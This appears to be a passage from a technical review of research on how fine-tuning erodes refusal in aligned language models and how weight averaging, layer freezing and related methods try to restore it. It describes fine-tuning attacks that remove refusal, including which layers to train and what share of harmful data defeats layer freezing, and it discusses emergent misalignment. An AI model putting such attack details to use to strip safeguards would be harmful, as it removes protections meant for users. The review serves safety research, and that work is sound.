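At the end of the request, every fine-tune, including the most compliant one, kept the original distinction between harmful and harmless requests. At the end of the template, however, harmful requests moved towards the harmless side, while harmless requests did not move. In the fine-tunes with weakened refusal, the probe missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at this position when it used the aligned model's threshold. Across all 138 models, compliance tended to rise more when less of the distinction was retained at this position (rank correlation −0.87).

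The row for length is a control. It shows that fine-tuning disturbs the end of the template even for a property unrelated to safety, as expected, since training on answers changes the state that produces their first token. But retention for length tracked refusal much less closely than retention for harmfulness did. In all eight models, every fine-tune that weakened refusal had lower retention for harmfulness than every fine-tune that preserved refusal. The same was true for length in only two models.

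The row for other sources shows that "intact" slightly overstates the result at the end of the request. Cao and colleagues took their harmful and harmless requests from different datasets, so the probes could partly rely on differences between the datasets. On requests from other sources, the probes were weaker even in the aligned models, and fine-tuning somewhat reduced their ability to separate harmful from harmless requests at both positions.

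If the probe score at the end of the template resembles the margin in the illustration, two results contradict the simplest version of that illustration. First, in the fine-tunes that weakened refusal, the gap between the mean scores of harmful and harmless requests shrank to 0.53 of its original size, but the spread of the scores also grew by a factor of 1.30. Second, most of the harmful requests that the fine-tuned model answered had not been borderline before fine-tuning. The aligned model's scores were only slightly better than chance at predicting which requests the fine-tuned model would answer, while the fine-tuned model's own scores predicted this well. So fine-tuning changes the scores of some requests much more than others.

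Three requests to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct illustrate this. Each is scored on a scale where the average harmless request is 0 and the average harmful request is 1. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the score for a request for tools to scrape email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01, and the model answered it. A request about stealing personal information stayed at 0.99, and the model refused. The score for a request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria fell from 0.97 to 0.30, but the model still declined, giving a warning instead of its stock refusal. The score therefore reflects a tendency to refuse but doesn't determine whether the model will.

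The timing also suggests that the score doesn't fully explain the rise in compliance. After 25 of the 200 training steps, median retention at the end of the template was already 0.50, close to its final 0.45, but compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. The other 13 points came while retention hardly changed. A threshold or a change that the probe doesn't detect could produce this pattern. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim about either position.

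*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the curvature of the safety loss. According to the paper, alignment mainly controls how internal signs of harm lead to a refusal, and benign fine-tuning disrupts this route in the late MLP modules, which process each token's state separately. Cao and colleagues also found the largest loss in MLP outputs, but it began earlier, between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers. Their LoRA runs trained only attention weights, so the MLP outputs must have changed because the inputs did. A change in MLP outputs therefore doesn't necessarily mean that fine-tuning changed the MLP weights.

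### Which layers carry refusal

Patching can test cause and effect more directly than a probe, because researchers change the hidden state and observe what the model does next. In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six aligned checkpoints with 7 to 14 billion parameters on up to 100 harmful examples. They then ran each fine-tuned model alongside its original on the same text. For each token of the answer, they replaced the fine-tuned model's whole hidden state at one chosen layer with the original's, and the fine-tuned model's remaining layers completed the computation.

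Patching early layers had little effect, but patching from a certain depth onward abruptly restored refusal. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, this happened at about layer 15 to 17. The layers above that point had also been through harmful fine-tuning, but they still produced a refusal when they received the original hidden state.

It would be natural to conclude that the harm lies in the lower layers and that freezing them during fine-tuning would protect refusal. Lee and colleagues froze layers 0 to 17 of the Llama model and repeated the attack with 100 harmful examples. Refusal still fell from over 90% to between 0% and 1%. The same approach failed on the other five checkpoints. When Lee and colleagues patched the Llama models again, the depth at which refusal came back had moved:

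| Layers frozen during the attack | Layer at which patching restores refusal |
|---|---|
| None | 15 |
| 0–5 | 15 |
| 0–17 | 27–28 |
| 0–23 | 29–30 |
| 0–27 | 30 or above |

Patching finds a depth at which the original model's state contains enough to produce a refusal, but training can also break refusal at other depths. Lee and colleagues removed most refusals on all six checkpoints by training only the bottom four layers, and on five of them by training only the top four.

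However, the two attacks had different effects on harm. After the attack that trained the bottom four layers, Llama Guard marked between 50% and 95% of responses as unsafe. After the attack that trained the top four, Qwen2.5-14B explicitly refused only 1–3% of requests, but Llama Guard marked no more than 2% of its responses as unsafe. The model had mostly stopped using refusal phrases without giving harmful help. Freezing the lower layers had a milder effect of the same kind. Among responses from the six checkpoints, the share that neither refused explicitly nor counted as unsafe rose from 7% to 30%, and two thirds of these responses contained a legal or ethical warning. A refusal curve based only on phrases would show a collapse in all these cases.

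Freezing layers helped when the training data contained few harmful examples. The Llama model with frozen layers still refused after training on ten harmful examples, but not after 25. When 5% of the training data was harmful, it refused 74–92% of harmful requests, but at 15% it refused only 8–14%. Freezing could protect a company whose data contains a few harmful examples by accident, but not one whose customer chooses the proportion of harmful data.

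Lee and colleagues also applied a frozen probe. With 100 harmful examples, it still ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one with a probability between 0.75 and 0.995. But the scores had shifted so far that the original threshold was often close to useless, with an accuracy of 60% or less in 49 of 72 tests.

Base models without safety training separated the two kinds of request almost as well as their aligned versions, with ranking probabilities of 0.91–0.94 compared with 0.95–0.98. Pretraining therefore seems to supply most of the distinction, and safety training connects it to refusal. This makes the distinction's survival after fine-tuning less surprising, and also a poor measure of how much of the safety training is left.

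### Why an initially harmless direction doesn't stay harmless

The harmful examples in these attacks directly train the model not to refuse, unlike the examples in Alpaca and GSM8K. An update for an unrelated task should at first have almost no component in the few directions that matter for refusal, but Springer and colleagues argue that this protection doesn't last because training follows a curved path.

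A model with two parameters, x and y, illustrates this. Its fine-tuning loss is x + xy and its safety loss is ½λy², so only y affects safety. At the starting point (0, 0), the fine-tuning loss slopes only in x, so the first step lowers x and leaves y unchanged. Once x is negative, raising y reduces the fine-tuning loss, so training also raises y. The model is at about (−0.1, 0.005) at training time t = 0.1 and about (−0.2, 0.02) at t = 0.2. Doubling the training time multiplies y by 4 and the safety loss by 16.

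Springer and colleagues give three conditions for this to happen in a real model. Let F be the curvature of the safety loss at the aligned model, and let P be the projection onto the d directions in which that loss curves most sharply. As before, g is the first fine-tuning gradient and H is the curvature of the fine-tuning loss.

- *Low-rank sensitivity*: nearly all of the curvature in F lies in those d directions.
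- *Initial orthogonality*: the component of g in those directions, Pg, has a length of at most ε.
- *Curvature coupling*: the bending of the path reaches those directions, so that F^½PHg has a length of at least γ.

Early in training, the movement in the sensitive directions, weighted by their curvature, is then at least

½γt² − εt,

apart from terms of order t³. The safety loss is about half the square of this. If ε is negligible, it is therefore at least γ²t⁴/8, which is the fourth-power law. (Springer and colleagues' summary of the law has a further factor λ for curvature, but their γ already includes it.) The bound only becomes positive after t = 2ε/γ. Making the first gradient more orthogonal lowers ε but does nothing to the term with γ, so it can't prevent the drift.

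The fourth-power law gives a minimum for the safety loss early in training, as a function of training time rather than α. If the model at (−0.2, 0.02) is the finished fine-tune, the checkpoint at half the training time is (−0.1, 0.005), with a sixteenth of the final safety loss. The blend at α = 0.5 is (−0.1, 0.01), with a quarter of the final loss. Blending multiplies the final movement in every direction by α, so near the aligned model the safety loss grows with α², however much the training path curved. An interpolation curve therefore can't confirm or refute the fourth-power law. Neither power describes the refusal rate, which can stay flat while the loss rises and then drop as requests cross the boundary.

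Springer and colleagues tested other parts of the theory on Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct. To check the first condition, they estimated curvature from 100 safe responses, after compressing the gradients to 4,096 dimensions, and found it concentrated in a few directions. If each response supplied one gradient, the estimate could show curvature in at most 100 directions, so some of that concentration would come from the method.

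They also computed an overlap score, which measures how much of a fine-tune's weight difference lies in the sharply curved directions. With full fine-tuning, risky financial advice and bad medical advice scored much like openly harmful data, while ordinary datasets scored lower. The score did not clearly work for LoRA. Computing it requires the finished fine-tune's weights, so it can flag a problem before safety testing but not before training.

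Springer and colleagues say that losing alignment is inevitable under their conditions, but their experiments give no reason to think that those conditions always hold. They write that every fine-tune made the models more harmful, but LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 1.10 for harmfulness on a scale from 1 to 5 after LoRA training on either GSM8K or dialogue summaries, compared with 1.11 before. In Cao and colleagues' larger set, 54 of 138 fine-tunes stayed below the 10-point threshold.

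### Does fine-tuning send a model back?

A different account is that fine-tuning undoes alignment and lets the base model's behavior return. Giordani (2025) argues in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* that this explains emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behavior that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad data. The experiments compare the base and Instruct versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B with an insecure version, made by fine-tuning the Instruct model on code with security flaws.

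The base and insecure models assigned similar probabilities to a reply in which an assistant wishes to kill people, both much higher than the Instruct model's. Giordani took the average difference between the Instruct and base models' activations on insecure code and measured how far the insecure model's activations lay along that direction. They were close to the Instruct model's in early layers and moved towards the base model's in deeper layers.

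This is reasonable evidence that the model lost some of the effect of alignment training. It doesn't rule out that something new also appeared, because a projection onto one direction ignores movement in all the others. A model could move halfway back towards its base model and also move a long way in other directions.

The evidence from gradients is weaker. Giordani compared the gradients from insecure code with those from the same code given in reply to prompts that present it as educational, and found that they often pointed in opposite directions. But the gradients were mean-centered, and if the mean was taken over both sets together, centering alone could create the opposition. For example, the gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, but subtracting their mean, (10, 0), turns them into (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1.

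Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a tendency to revert from the equations of supervised training. Let p be the probability that the model ends up giving an aligned response. Their equation for the change in p contains a driving force, which depends on the training data, and a rebound force, which depends on the model's current outputs. If each training example affects only its own tokens, the rebound force is

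−p · S⁺ + (1 − p) · S⁻.

Here S⁺ is the sum of the squared token probabilities within aligned responses, and S⁻ is the same sum for misaligned ones. The sum is 1 if the next token is certain and 0.1 if ten tokens are equally likely. With p = 0.9 and ten equally likely tokens in both kinds of response, the rebound force is −0.08. If every aligned response opens with the same token, the force is −0.89. A model that always refuses in the same words should therefore lose its refusals more easily than one that refuses in varied ways.

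The equation multiplies both forces by p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Under a constant push, a model that almost always refuses therefore changes slowly at first and fastest around p = 0.5. This also produces an S-shaped curve like the one in the illustration, but again over training rather than interpolation.

When S⁺ and S⁻ are equal, the force in the rebound formula is zero at p = 0.5, so it pulls towards an even balance of aligned and misaligned responses. The formula doesn't include the base model, whose balance may have been different.

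Huang and colleagues gave base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters basic instruction training on a cleaned version of Alpaca, then trained them to be safe, and finally trained them on unsafe responses. Safety fell rapidly to its starting level, however long the safety training had lasted. Similarly, models trained to be misaligned recovered within a few steps of training on benign data. In both cases the second dataset trained the models toward the behavior they ended up with, so the results don't isolate the rebound force.

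A better test used Alpaca for the second stage, because Alpaca contains little about safety. Safety fell again, and it fell faster after training on refusals from a fixed template than after training on varied ones, as the theory predicts. But Alpaca was also used for the initial instruction training, so the second stage repeated the training that had produced the starting point. That would push a model back towards the starting point even without a rebound force.

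Two models can have the same refusal rate after "reversion" and still differ in ways that affect later training. Huang and colleagues took reversed models whose safety scores matched the original starting level and trained them to be safe again. The models relearned faster when their first round of safety training had been longer.

*A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion* (2026) makes the most explicitly geometric claim, that reversion follows a persistent direction that early training sets. But the harmful fine-tune at the start of this section moved the weights of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by only 0.071, and the base model's weights are 26 away. Even if the whole update had pointed straight at the base model, it would have covered 0.3% of the distance. So a model can return to something like its base model's behavior without returning to its base model's weights. A small component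 along a reversion direction could still matter if the model is sensitive enough to it.

To test whether fine-tuning only brings back the base model's behavior, one could give both models the same harmful requests in the same format. If the fine-tuned model gave useful help more often, a return to the base model's behavior couldn't fully explain the loss of refusal, although the extra help might come from instruction training that survived fine-tuning.

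### Whether safety has directions of its own

If safety occupied its own set of directions in weight space, a developer could remove the harmful part of a fine-tune and keep the useful part. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models with about 1 to 7 billion parameters. Their candidates were the strongest singular directions of the weight difference between each base model and its aligned version. They repeated the tests with base models they had trained only on safe responses.

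The first experiment compared models fine-tuned on useful data (math problems) with models fine-tuned on harmful data. The candidate directions contained about as much of each update as random directions would, and the share was the same for useful and harmful updates. Yet keeping only the part of an update in the candidate directions preserved more of its effect than keeping an equally large part in random directions, both for gains in mathematics and for increases in harmfulness. The candidate directions therefore affect behavior more than random ones do, but they aren't specific to safety.

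Next they mixed harmful examples into the math data, at 20% of the total, and tried to filter the harm out of the resulting update. For Qwen-2.5 7B, the unfiltered fine-tune raised accuracy on GSM8K from 74% to 81% and the harmfulness score from 1.30 to 1.96 out of 5. Filtering with half of the candidate safety directions reduced these to 75% and 1.60, while the same number of random directions gave 75% and 1.48. Both filters removed most of the accuracy gain, and the candidate directions did no better than random ones. Because the unfiltered increase in harmfulness was small, these experiments could miss a modest advantage.

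Ponkshe and colleagues' third test measured how much the main directions of different updates overlap. Harmful updates overlapped more with useful updates than with the alignment update. The researchers take this as evidence against a shared safety subspace. But it isn't evidence against reversion, because an update and its exact reverse span the same directions, so strengthening alignment and undoing it can produce the same overlap.

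Finally, Ponkshe and colleagues compared the activations that harmful and useful prompts produce, found that the main directions overlapped, and concluded that safety isn't linearly separable. Their measurement is compatible with the apparently contradictory result of Cao and colleagues, whose linear probes separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. Suppose that harmful prompts produce the activations (−10, 1) and (10, 1), and harmless ones (−10, −1) and (10, −1). Both sets vary almost entirely along the first coordinate, so their main directions are identical, but the second coordinate still separates them without error. Overlap between the main directions therefore isn't evidence against linear separability along a weaker one. Ponkshe and colleagues also measured activations at the last token the model generated, while Cao and colleagues used tokens before the answer.

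The results also don't rule out the sensitive directions in Springer and colleagues' theory. Those directions come from the curvature of the safety loss, while Ponkshe and colleagues derived theirs from the weight change that alignment made. The theory also allows sensitive directions to be useful for other tasks. If mathematics and refusal depended on the same directions, training on mathematics would be more likely to disturb refusal, and filtering out those directions would reduce mathematical ability, as filtering did in Ponkshe and colleagues' experiments.

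Lee and colleagues removed the two strongest singular directions from the harmful update to each weight matrix, which restored refusal to 76–100% on four checkpoints. Removing two random directions never brought it above 26%. But the top two directions contained about 60% of the squared length of a standard update, so removing them also shrank the update far more than removing random ones did. When an attacker spread the update over more directions, removing the top two restored no refusal on Llama-3.1-8B. Short attacks therefore commonly concentrate the update in a few directions, but refusal can be lost without that concentration.

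Ponkshe and colleagues' results conflict most clearly with those for AsFT, a method from Yang, Zhang and colleagues that penalizes movement away from the line between the base and aligned models. AsFT kept accuracy on the new task, while Ponkshe and colleagues' filter lost most of the gain in mathematics. This could be because AsFT's penalty acts throughout training, so the model can learn the task another way, whereas the filter removes parts of a finished update. Ponkshe and colleagues have better evidence on whether the direction is specific to safety, because they compared their directions with the same number of random ones.

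## Averaging a fine-tuned model with its aligned original to restore refusal

A company that fine-tunes an aligned model usually still has the original. If fine-tuning weakened refusal, the company can average the two models' weights at several values of α, where α = 0 is the original and α = 1 is the fine-tuned model. It then tests these blends and looks for one that keeps the new skill but refuses nearly as often as the original. This requires no further training, safety data or separately computed safety vector.

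Farn, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-2B-It and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They fine-tuned each model with LoRA on step-by-step reasoning, patient-doctor conversations, code, and tool calls. Fine-tuning was short, and for the first three tasks it ran for 500 steps of eight examples, less than half a pass through the 9,000 training examples. They built blends at α from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 and kept the one with the best task score on validation data.

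The safety tests used AdvBench and HEx-PHI, which has 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, with the WildGuard classifier as the judge. The table gives each result for the aligned model, the fine-tuned model and the blend, in that order. The fine-tuned and blended results are averages over three random seeds. Task scores are out of 100, and the medical and tool scores measure similarity to reference answers.

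| Model and task | Task score | ASR, AdvBench (%) | ASR, HEx-PHI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, reasoning | 61.3 / 67.8 / 69.2 | 0.0 / 4.3 / 0.6 | 1.2 / 12.4 / 6.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, medical | 52.4 / 57.1 / 57.4 | 0.0 / 30.1 / 0.3 | 1.2 / 38.9 / 4.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, code | 71.6 / 74.2 / 75.3 | 0.0 / 2.3 / 0.7 | 1.2 / 11.7 / 4.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, tools | 89.8 / 89.9 / 92.7 | 0.0 / 0.8 / 0.8 | 1.2 / 3.5 / 2.4 |
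| Gemma-2-2B, reasoning | 29.0 / 39.2 / 40.1 | 0.6 / 0.4 / 0.1 | 0.0 / 0.5 / 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, medical | 51.5 / 52.5 / 52.4 | 0.6 / 1.4 / 1.2 | 0.0 / 1.9 / 1.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, code | 52.0 / 52.6 / 53.0 | 0.6 / 2.8 / 1.7 | 0.0 / 5.8 / 3.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, tools | 72.8 / 88.0 / 87.9 | 0.6 / 0.6 / 0.6 | 0.0 / 0.1 / 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reasoning | 24.2 / 65.9 / 67.0 | 0.4 / 2.4 / 1.0 | 9.1 / 17.9 / 12.3 |
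| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 52.7 / 57.5 / 57.2 | 0.4 / 0.8 / 0.5 | 9.1 / 12.4 / 11.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, code | 85.9 / 88.1 / 89.4 | 0.4 / 0.6 / 0.3 | 9.1 / 8.0 / 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, tools | 93.6 / 93.7 / 94.9 | 0.4 / 0.6 / 0.1 | 9.1 / 8.1 / 9.4 |

The blend beat the fine-tuned model on the task in 9 of the 12 cases and came within 0.3 points of it in the others. It also had a lower ASR on HEx-PHI in 10 cases. But many of these fine-tunes had done little damage. For example, the HEx-PHI difference for Qwen's code model is about one response in 990. The best evidence comes from the few rows where refusal clearly got worse, above all Llama's medical model. Even there, the blend's ASR on HEx-PHI was more than three times the original's, and in the reasoning row it was five times. Averaging also brought no improvement in some categories of harmful request.

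Farn and colleagues compared averaging with two common ways to restrain training, dropout and weight decay, and neither reliably preserved refusal. Weight decay was a weak comparison, because at their learning rate even the strongest setting would shrink the LoRA weights by only about 2.5% over 500 steps. Yet Llama's reasoning model had an AdvBench ASR of 15.4% with weight decay and 4.3% without. If both trained for the same time, such a small change in the weights shouldn't affect ASR that much, which suggests that ASR can vary a lot between nearly identical fine-tunes.

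The blends also recovered most of the general instruction-following that Llama had lost in fine-tuning. Averaging also reduced the damage at other sizes, from 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, although larger models were not consistently more or less vulnerable. Farn and colleagues used only benign training data and deliberately left out jailbreaks. They didn't test over-refusal, so it is unknown whether the blends decline more harmless requests than the fine-tuned models do.

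### Choosing the coefficient

Picking the blend with the best validation score ignores safety. This rule worked for linear averaging here because the best-scoring blends happened to refuse well. Farn and colleagues also tried two other merging methods. DARE randomly drops part of the weight difference and scales up the rest to compensate, while SLERP follows an arc between the two models instead of a straight line. Llama's medical model shows how the same rule can go wrong with these methods.

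| Llama-3-8B, medical | Task score | ASR, AdvBench | ASR, HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 52.42 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Linear blend | 57.38 | 0.3% | 4.1% |
| DARE blend | 57.58 | 5.6% | 23.4% |
| SLERP blend | 57.89 | 5.8% | 24.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 57.11 | 30.1% | 38.9% |

After a short fine-tune, the two models' weights are almost parallel, so the arc that SLERP follows nearly coincides with the straight line between them. The two methods should therefore give almost the same model at the same α. The ASR gap most likely arose because selecting α by validation score led to a larger α for SLERP, raising the task score by half a point and making the model answer six times as many HEx-PHI requests.

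A safer rule is to set a limit on ASR and take the best task score among the blends that meet it. Farn and colleagues plot their full sweep over α but give numbers only for the selected blends, without their coefficients, so the rule can be applied here only to the blends in the table. A 5% limit on HEx-PHI selects the linear blend, which keeps all of the task gain. A 6% limit on AdvBench selects the SLERP blend, which answers almost a quarter of the HEx-PHI prompts, so the limit's usefulness depends on which prompts are used to measure ASR.

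The linear blend's ASR of 4.1% on 330 requests has a 95% interval of about 2.4% to 6.8%, so its true rate could be above the 5% limit. A cautious developer would apply the limit to the upper end of the interval. Testing nine blends and keeping one also favours a blend that happened to do well on those requests, so the final ASR should come from requests that weren't used to choose the blend.

The CommonsenseQA rule described earlier, from *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, does the reverse by limiting how much ability the model can lose. In that paper, the further training was meant to make the model safer, and averaging with the original protects its other skills.

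For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the limit allowed the safety-trained model a share of only 0.1, and the attack success rate under noise added to the model's activations fell from 35% to 28%. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had a share of 0.5, and its rate fell from 57% to 22%. The limit also protects only the ability being tested. Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on CommonsenseQA stayed at 84%, but its score on GSM8K fell from 91% to 87%.

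### When the trade is favourable

Averaging can do better than an even trade because the two models are each near the best point for a different goal. Suppose the fine-tuned model is at a minimum of the task loss and the original at a minimum of the safety loss, with constant curvature along the line between them. A blend then keeps a share 1 − (1 − α)² of the improvement in task loss and takes on a share α² of the increase in safety loss:

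| α | Task improvement kept | Safety loss taken on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 51% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 91% | 49% |

The refusal rate can stay flat while the safety loss rises, so refusal can survive better than the last column suggests. The task score can also peak before α = 1 if fine-tuning moved the weights past their best point for the task. Some gains need only a small change to the weights. Qwen's reasoning score rose from 24.2 to 65.9 after about 4,000 examples, which looks more like learning the expected answer format than learning to reason.

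The same formula shows when averaging fails. If refusal collapses at α = 0.1, as it might after training on harmful examples, a blend that still refuses keeps less than 19% of the task improvement. The task can also have a threshold. In the Qwen3-4B pair described earlier, reasoning traces appeared between α = 0.3 and α = 0.7. If fine-tuning were meant to produce such traces and refusal failed over the same range, no α would give both. Averaging also can't help much if the new task consists of answering requests that the original model refuses.

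Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence in *SafeMERGE* on how good the trade is in practice. They fine-tuned four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K and on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, and used equal-weight merging with the original as a baseline. To assess safety, they measured the share of responses to DirectHarm, another set of harmful requests, that Llama Guard 3 marked unsafe.

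Across the eight combinations, merging kept 50% to 93% of the task gain and removed 56% to 100% of the added unsafe responses. If merging reduced both by the same proportion, the two percentages would add up to 100. Their sum was higher in every combination, but only slightly for Qwen-2.5-7B on GSM8K, where merging kept 50% of the gain and removed 56% of the added unsafe responses. For Llama-3.1-8B on the same task, the figures were 74% and 87%.

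The merging formula in Djuhera and colleagues' paper adds half the value of each original weight to the full value of the matching fine-tuned weight, which would make the merged weights about 1.5 times too large. The merged models score too well for that to be likely, so the researchers probably took a true average.

### Averaging while training

Another option is to average the weights during fine-tuning. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, keep an exponential moving average (EMA) of the checkpoints. After each training step t, they update it as

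EMA_t = η · EMA_{t−1} + (1 − η) · θ_t

where η is a number just below 1. Starting from the aligned model θ₀ and writing the sum out for T steps gives

EMA_T = η^T · θ₀ + (1 − η) · (θ_T + η·θ_{T−1} + η²·θ_{T−2} + … + η^{T−1}·θ₁).

The aligned model keeps a direct share of η^T, and the earlier checkpoints pull the average back towards it as well. If training moved in a straight line at constant speed, the EMA would equal an ordinary blend at

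α = 1 − η(1 − η^T) / (T(1 − η)).

| η | Steps | Direct share of the aligned model | Equivalent α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 200 | 13% | 0.57 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 0.004% | 0.90 |
| 0.999 | 200 | 82% | 0.09 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 37% | 0.37 |

The same η has a very different effect in a short run and a long one, and the developer has to pick it before seeing any results. Averaging after training lets the developer try many values of α with almost no extra compute. In the formula as printed, the gradients are computed at θ_t, not at the average, so the EMA doesn't stop training from leaving the safety basin. It produces a second model that lags behind the one being trained. Because real training paths bend, this second model can lie off the straight line between the original and fine-tuned models, and it might be better or worse than a blend the same distance from the original. A direct test would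 compare the two at equal task scores.

Kim and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on Dolly. With their starting settings, the attack success rate (ASR), measured by keyword matching, was 16.0%. Tuning the learning rate, batch size and related settings lowered it to 4.6%, and an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights lowered it to about 2.7%. Tuning the settings thus achieved about 85% of the total reduction. The percentages are consistent with using all 520 AdvBench requests. If so, the last two rates correspond to 24 and 14 responses, and their 95% confidence intervals overlap (3.1–6.8% and 1.6–4.5%). Fine-tuning on some datasets left nothing to repair. ASR was 0.0% after training on 15,000 examples from ORCA, another instruction dataset.

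They measured usefulness with MT-Bench, which scores general conversation from 1 to 10. It is a poor measure of what fine-tuning adds, because the original model may already score higher than the fine-tuned one. In *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), fine-tuning the same Llama model on Alpaca lowered its MT-Bench score from 6.31 to 5.06. When the original is better on both measures, moving back towards it can improve both without showing that any new skill survived.

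### Moving some layers more than others

A single α moves every layer by the same fraction. If only some layers damaged refusal, a developer could restore those and leave the rest alone. Safe LoRA tries to find them using the alignment difference, V = W_aligned − W_base, calculated separately for each weight matrix. It therefore needs the base model, which developers don't always publish. Let ΔW be the LoRA update to one matrix. The method computes

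C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

and measures the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW. If this is below a threshold τ, it replaces ΔW with CΔW. Hsu and colleagues describe this as projecting the update onto a safety subspace. Their idea is that an update pointing away from V is the cause of the lost refusals.

C multiplies each output direction of V by its squared strength divided by ‖V‖, so it is not really a projection, which would leave some directions unchanged and remove the others. For a matrix with d rows, the average of these factors is ‖V‖/d. The distance between the base and aligned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, over all their weights, was 26. Even if a single matrix with 4,096 rows had a difference that large, the average factor would be 0.006. Unless an update lies mostly along the strongest directions of V, applying C almost deletes it, which amounts to setting α near 0 for that layer.

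The exact formula for a projection, V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, reduces to the identity matrix when V is square and invertible, so it changes nothing. Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned square matrices in Llama-2-7B and report that the exact version also restored safety. That could happen only if V lacked full rank or the calculation suffered from rounding error.

The main results compare the original model, the plain LoRA fine-tune and Safe LoRA on each measure. The attack success rate (ASR) comes from keyword matching. The summarisation data contained 1,000 dialogues and 100 harmful examples.

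| Model and data | Usefulness | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, 100 harmful examples | 6.31 / 4.54 / 6.34 (MT-Bench) | 3.0 / 95.8 / 3.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 6.31 / 5.06 / 5.62 (MT-Bench) | 3.0 / 86.7 / 6.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, summaries | 34.0 / 50.7 / 49.8 (word overlap) | 3.0 / 45.5 / 8.8 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, summaries | 28.7 / 49.4 / 49.0 (word overlap) | 6.4 / 20.6 / 10.3 |

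In the first row, Hsu and colleagues changed every layer, and the result is almost identical to the original on both measures, as it would be if they had deleted the update. The summary rows are better evidence because fine-tuning had added a real skill and the model kept nearly all of it. Safe LoRA changed only 7 of the 64 updated matrices in Llama-2 (about 11%) and about 35% in Llama-3.

These results support changing a few layers but not the explanation in terms of safety directions. Resetting the same layers to their original weights, or replacing V with a random matrix, would test that explanation. Ponkshe and colleagues ran a similar control for their filter and found that the alignment directions did no better than random ones.

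The Alpaca row also shows a weakness of keyword matching. The attack success rate (ASR) of 86.7% suggests that refusal had nearly vanished, but GPT-4 rated the responses' average harmfulness at only 2.25 on a scale from 1 to 5. After fine-tuning on the 100 harmful examples, the ASR was 95.8% and the average harmfulness was 4.66. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows their method might design an update to get around it.

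SafeMERGE uses the same cosine test to find suspect layers, but averages them instead of applying C. Its formula for a layer below the threshold is

ΔW_merged = α · ΔW_fine-tuned + (1 − α) · ΔW_safe.

Djuhera and colleagues merge the fine-tuned model with a safe model instead of the original. They make the safe model by training the aligned model further on up to 2,500 safe responses to harmful requests, and the same safe model can repair several fine-tunes. The best thresholds were between 0.65 and 0.75, with α between 0.6 and 0.9. The method merged 28 or 29 of 64 layer updates in the Llama models and 34 of 56 in the Qwen models, although merging only eight removed much of the harm. Each cell below gives the task score followed by the percentage of unsafe responses on DirectHarm.

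| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Qwen-2.5-7B, GSM8K | Llama-2-7B, PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.8 / 11.3 | 54.6 / 14.2 | 55.2 / 5.0 |
| Fine-tuned | 78.2 / 28.3 | 77.0 / 22.1 | 72.6 / 12.5 |
| Merged with original | 77.1 / 13.5 | 65.7 / 17.7 | 64.5 / 8.1 |
| Safe LoRA | 77.9 / 15.1 | 78.1 / 19.4 | 71.4 / 10.7 |
| SafeMERGE | 78.5 / 8.8 | 78.4 / 10.1 | 72.2 / 8.1 |

SafeMERGE has the best balance in all three columns, but it had the advantage of being the only method that could use a model with extra safety training. This is probably why it became safer than the original in the first two columns. The fairer comparison is averaging every layer with the same safe model, which Djuhera and colleagues include as the extreme case of their threshold. They report that merging more layers improves safety but lowers task performance. They also seem to have tuned the threshold and α on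 GSM8K and DirectHarm, the benchmarks in the table.

Selecting layers by how far they had moved worked much worse than the cosine test. It lowered Llama-3.1's GSM8K score to 42.1, far below both the original and the fine-tuned model. Choosing the wrong layers to repair doesn't easily explain such a fall, since every layer should work in either version. Layers from the two models may not have worked well together, which is a reason to test the blended model even when both source models are good.

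Like Farn and colleagues, Djuhera and colleagues did not test jailbreaks. They measured general ability with an instruction-following test and MMLU. The original Llama-2 model scored 23.6% on MMLU, below the 25% expected from guessing among four answers, so MMLU could not detect a loss of ability for Llama-2. Neither test measures over-refusal, which is a particular risk here because the safe model's extra training consists of responses to harmful requests.

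### Following curvature, and a harder test

*Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* leaves the line between the two models altogether. It starts from the fine-tuned model and looks for a change that makes harmful text less likely without hurting the task. Formally, it maximises the loss on a set of harmful examples while letting the loss on benign examples rise by at most 0.1. The approximate solution is a step in the direction

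Δθ = H⁻¹g

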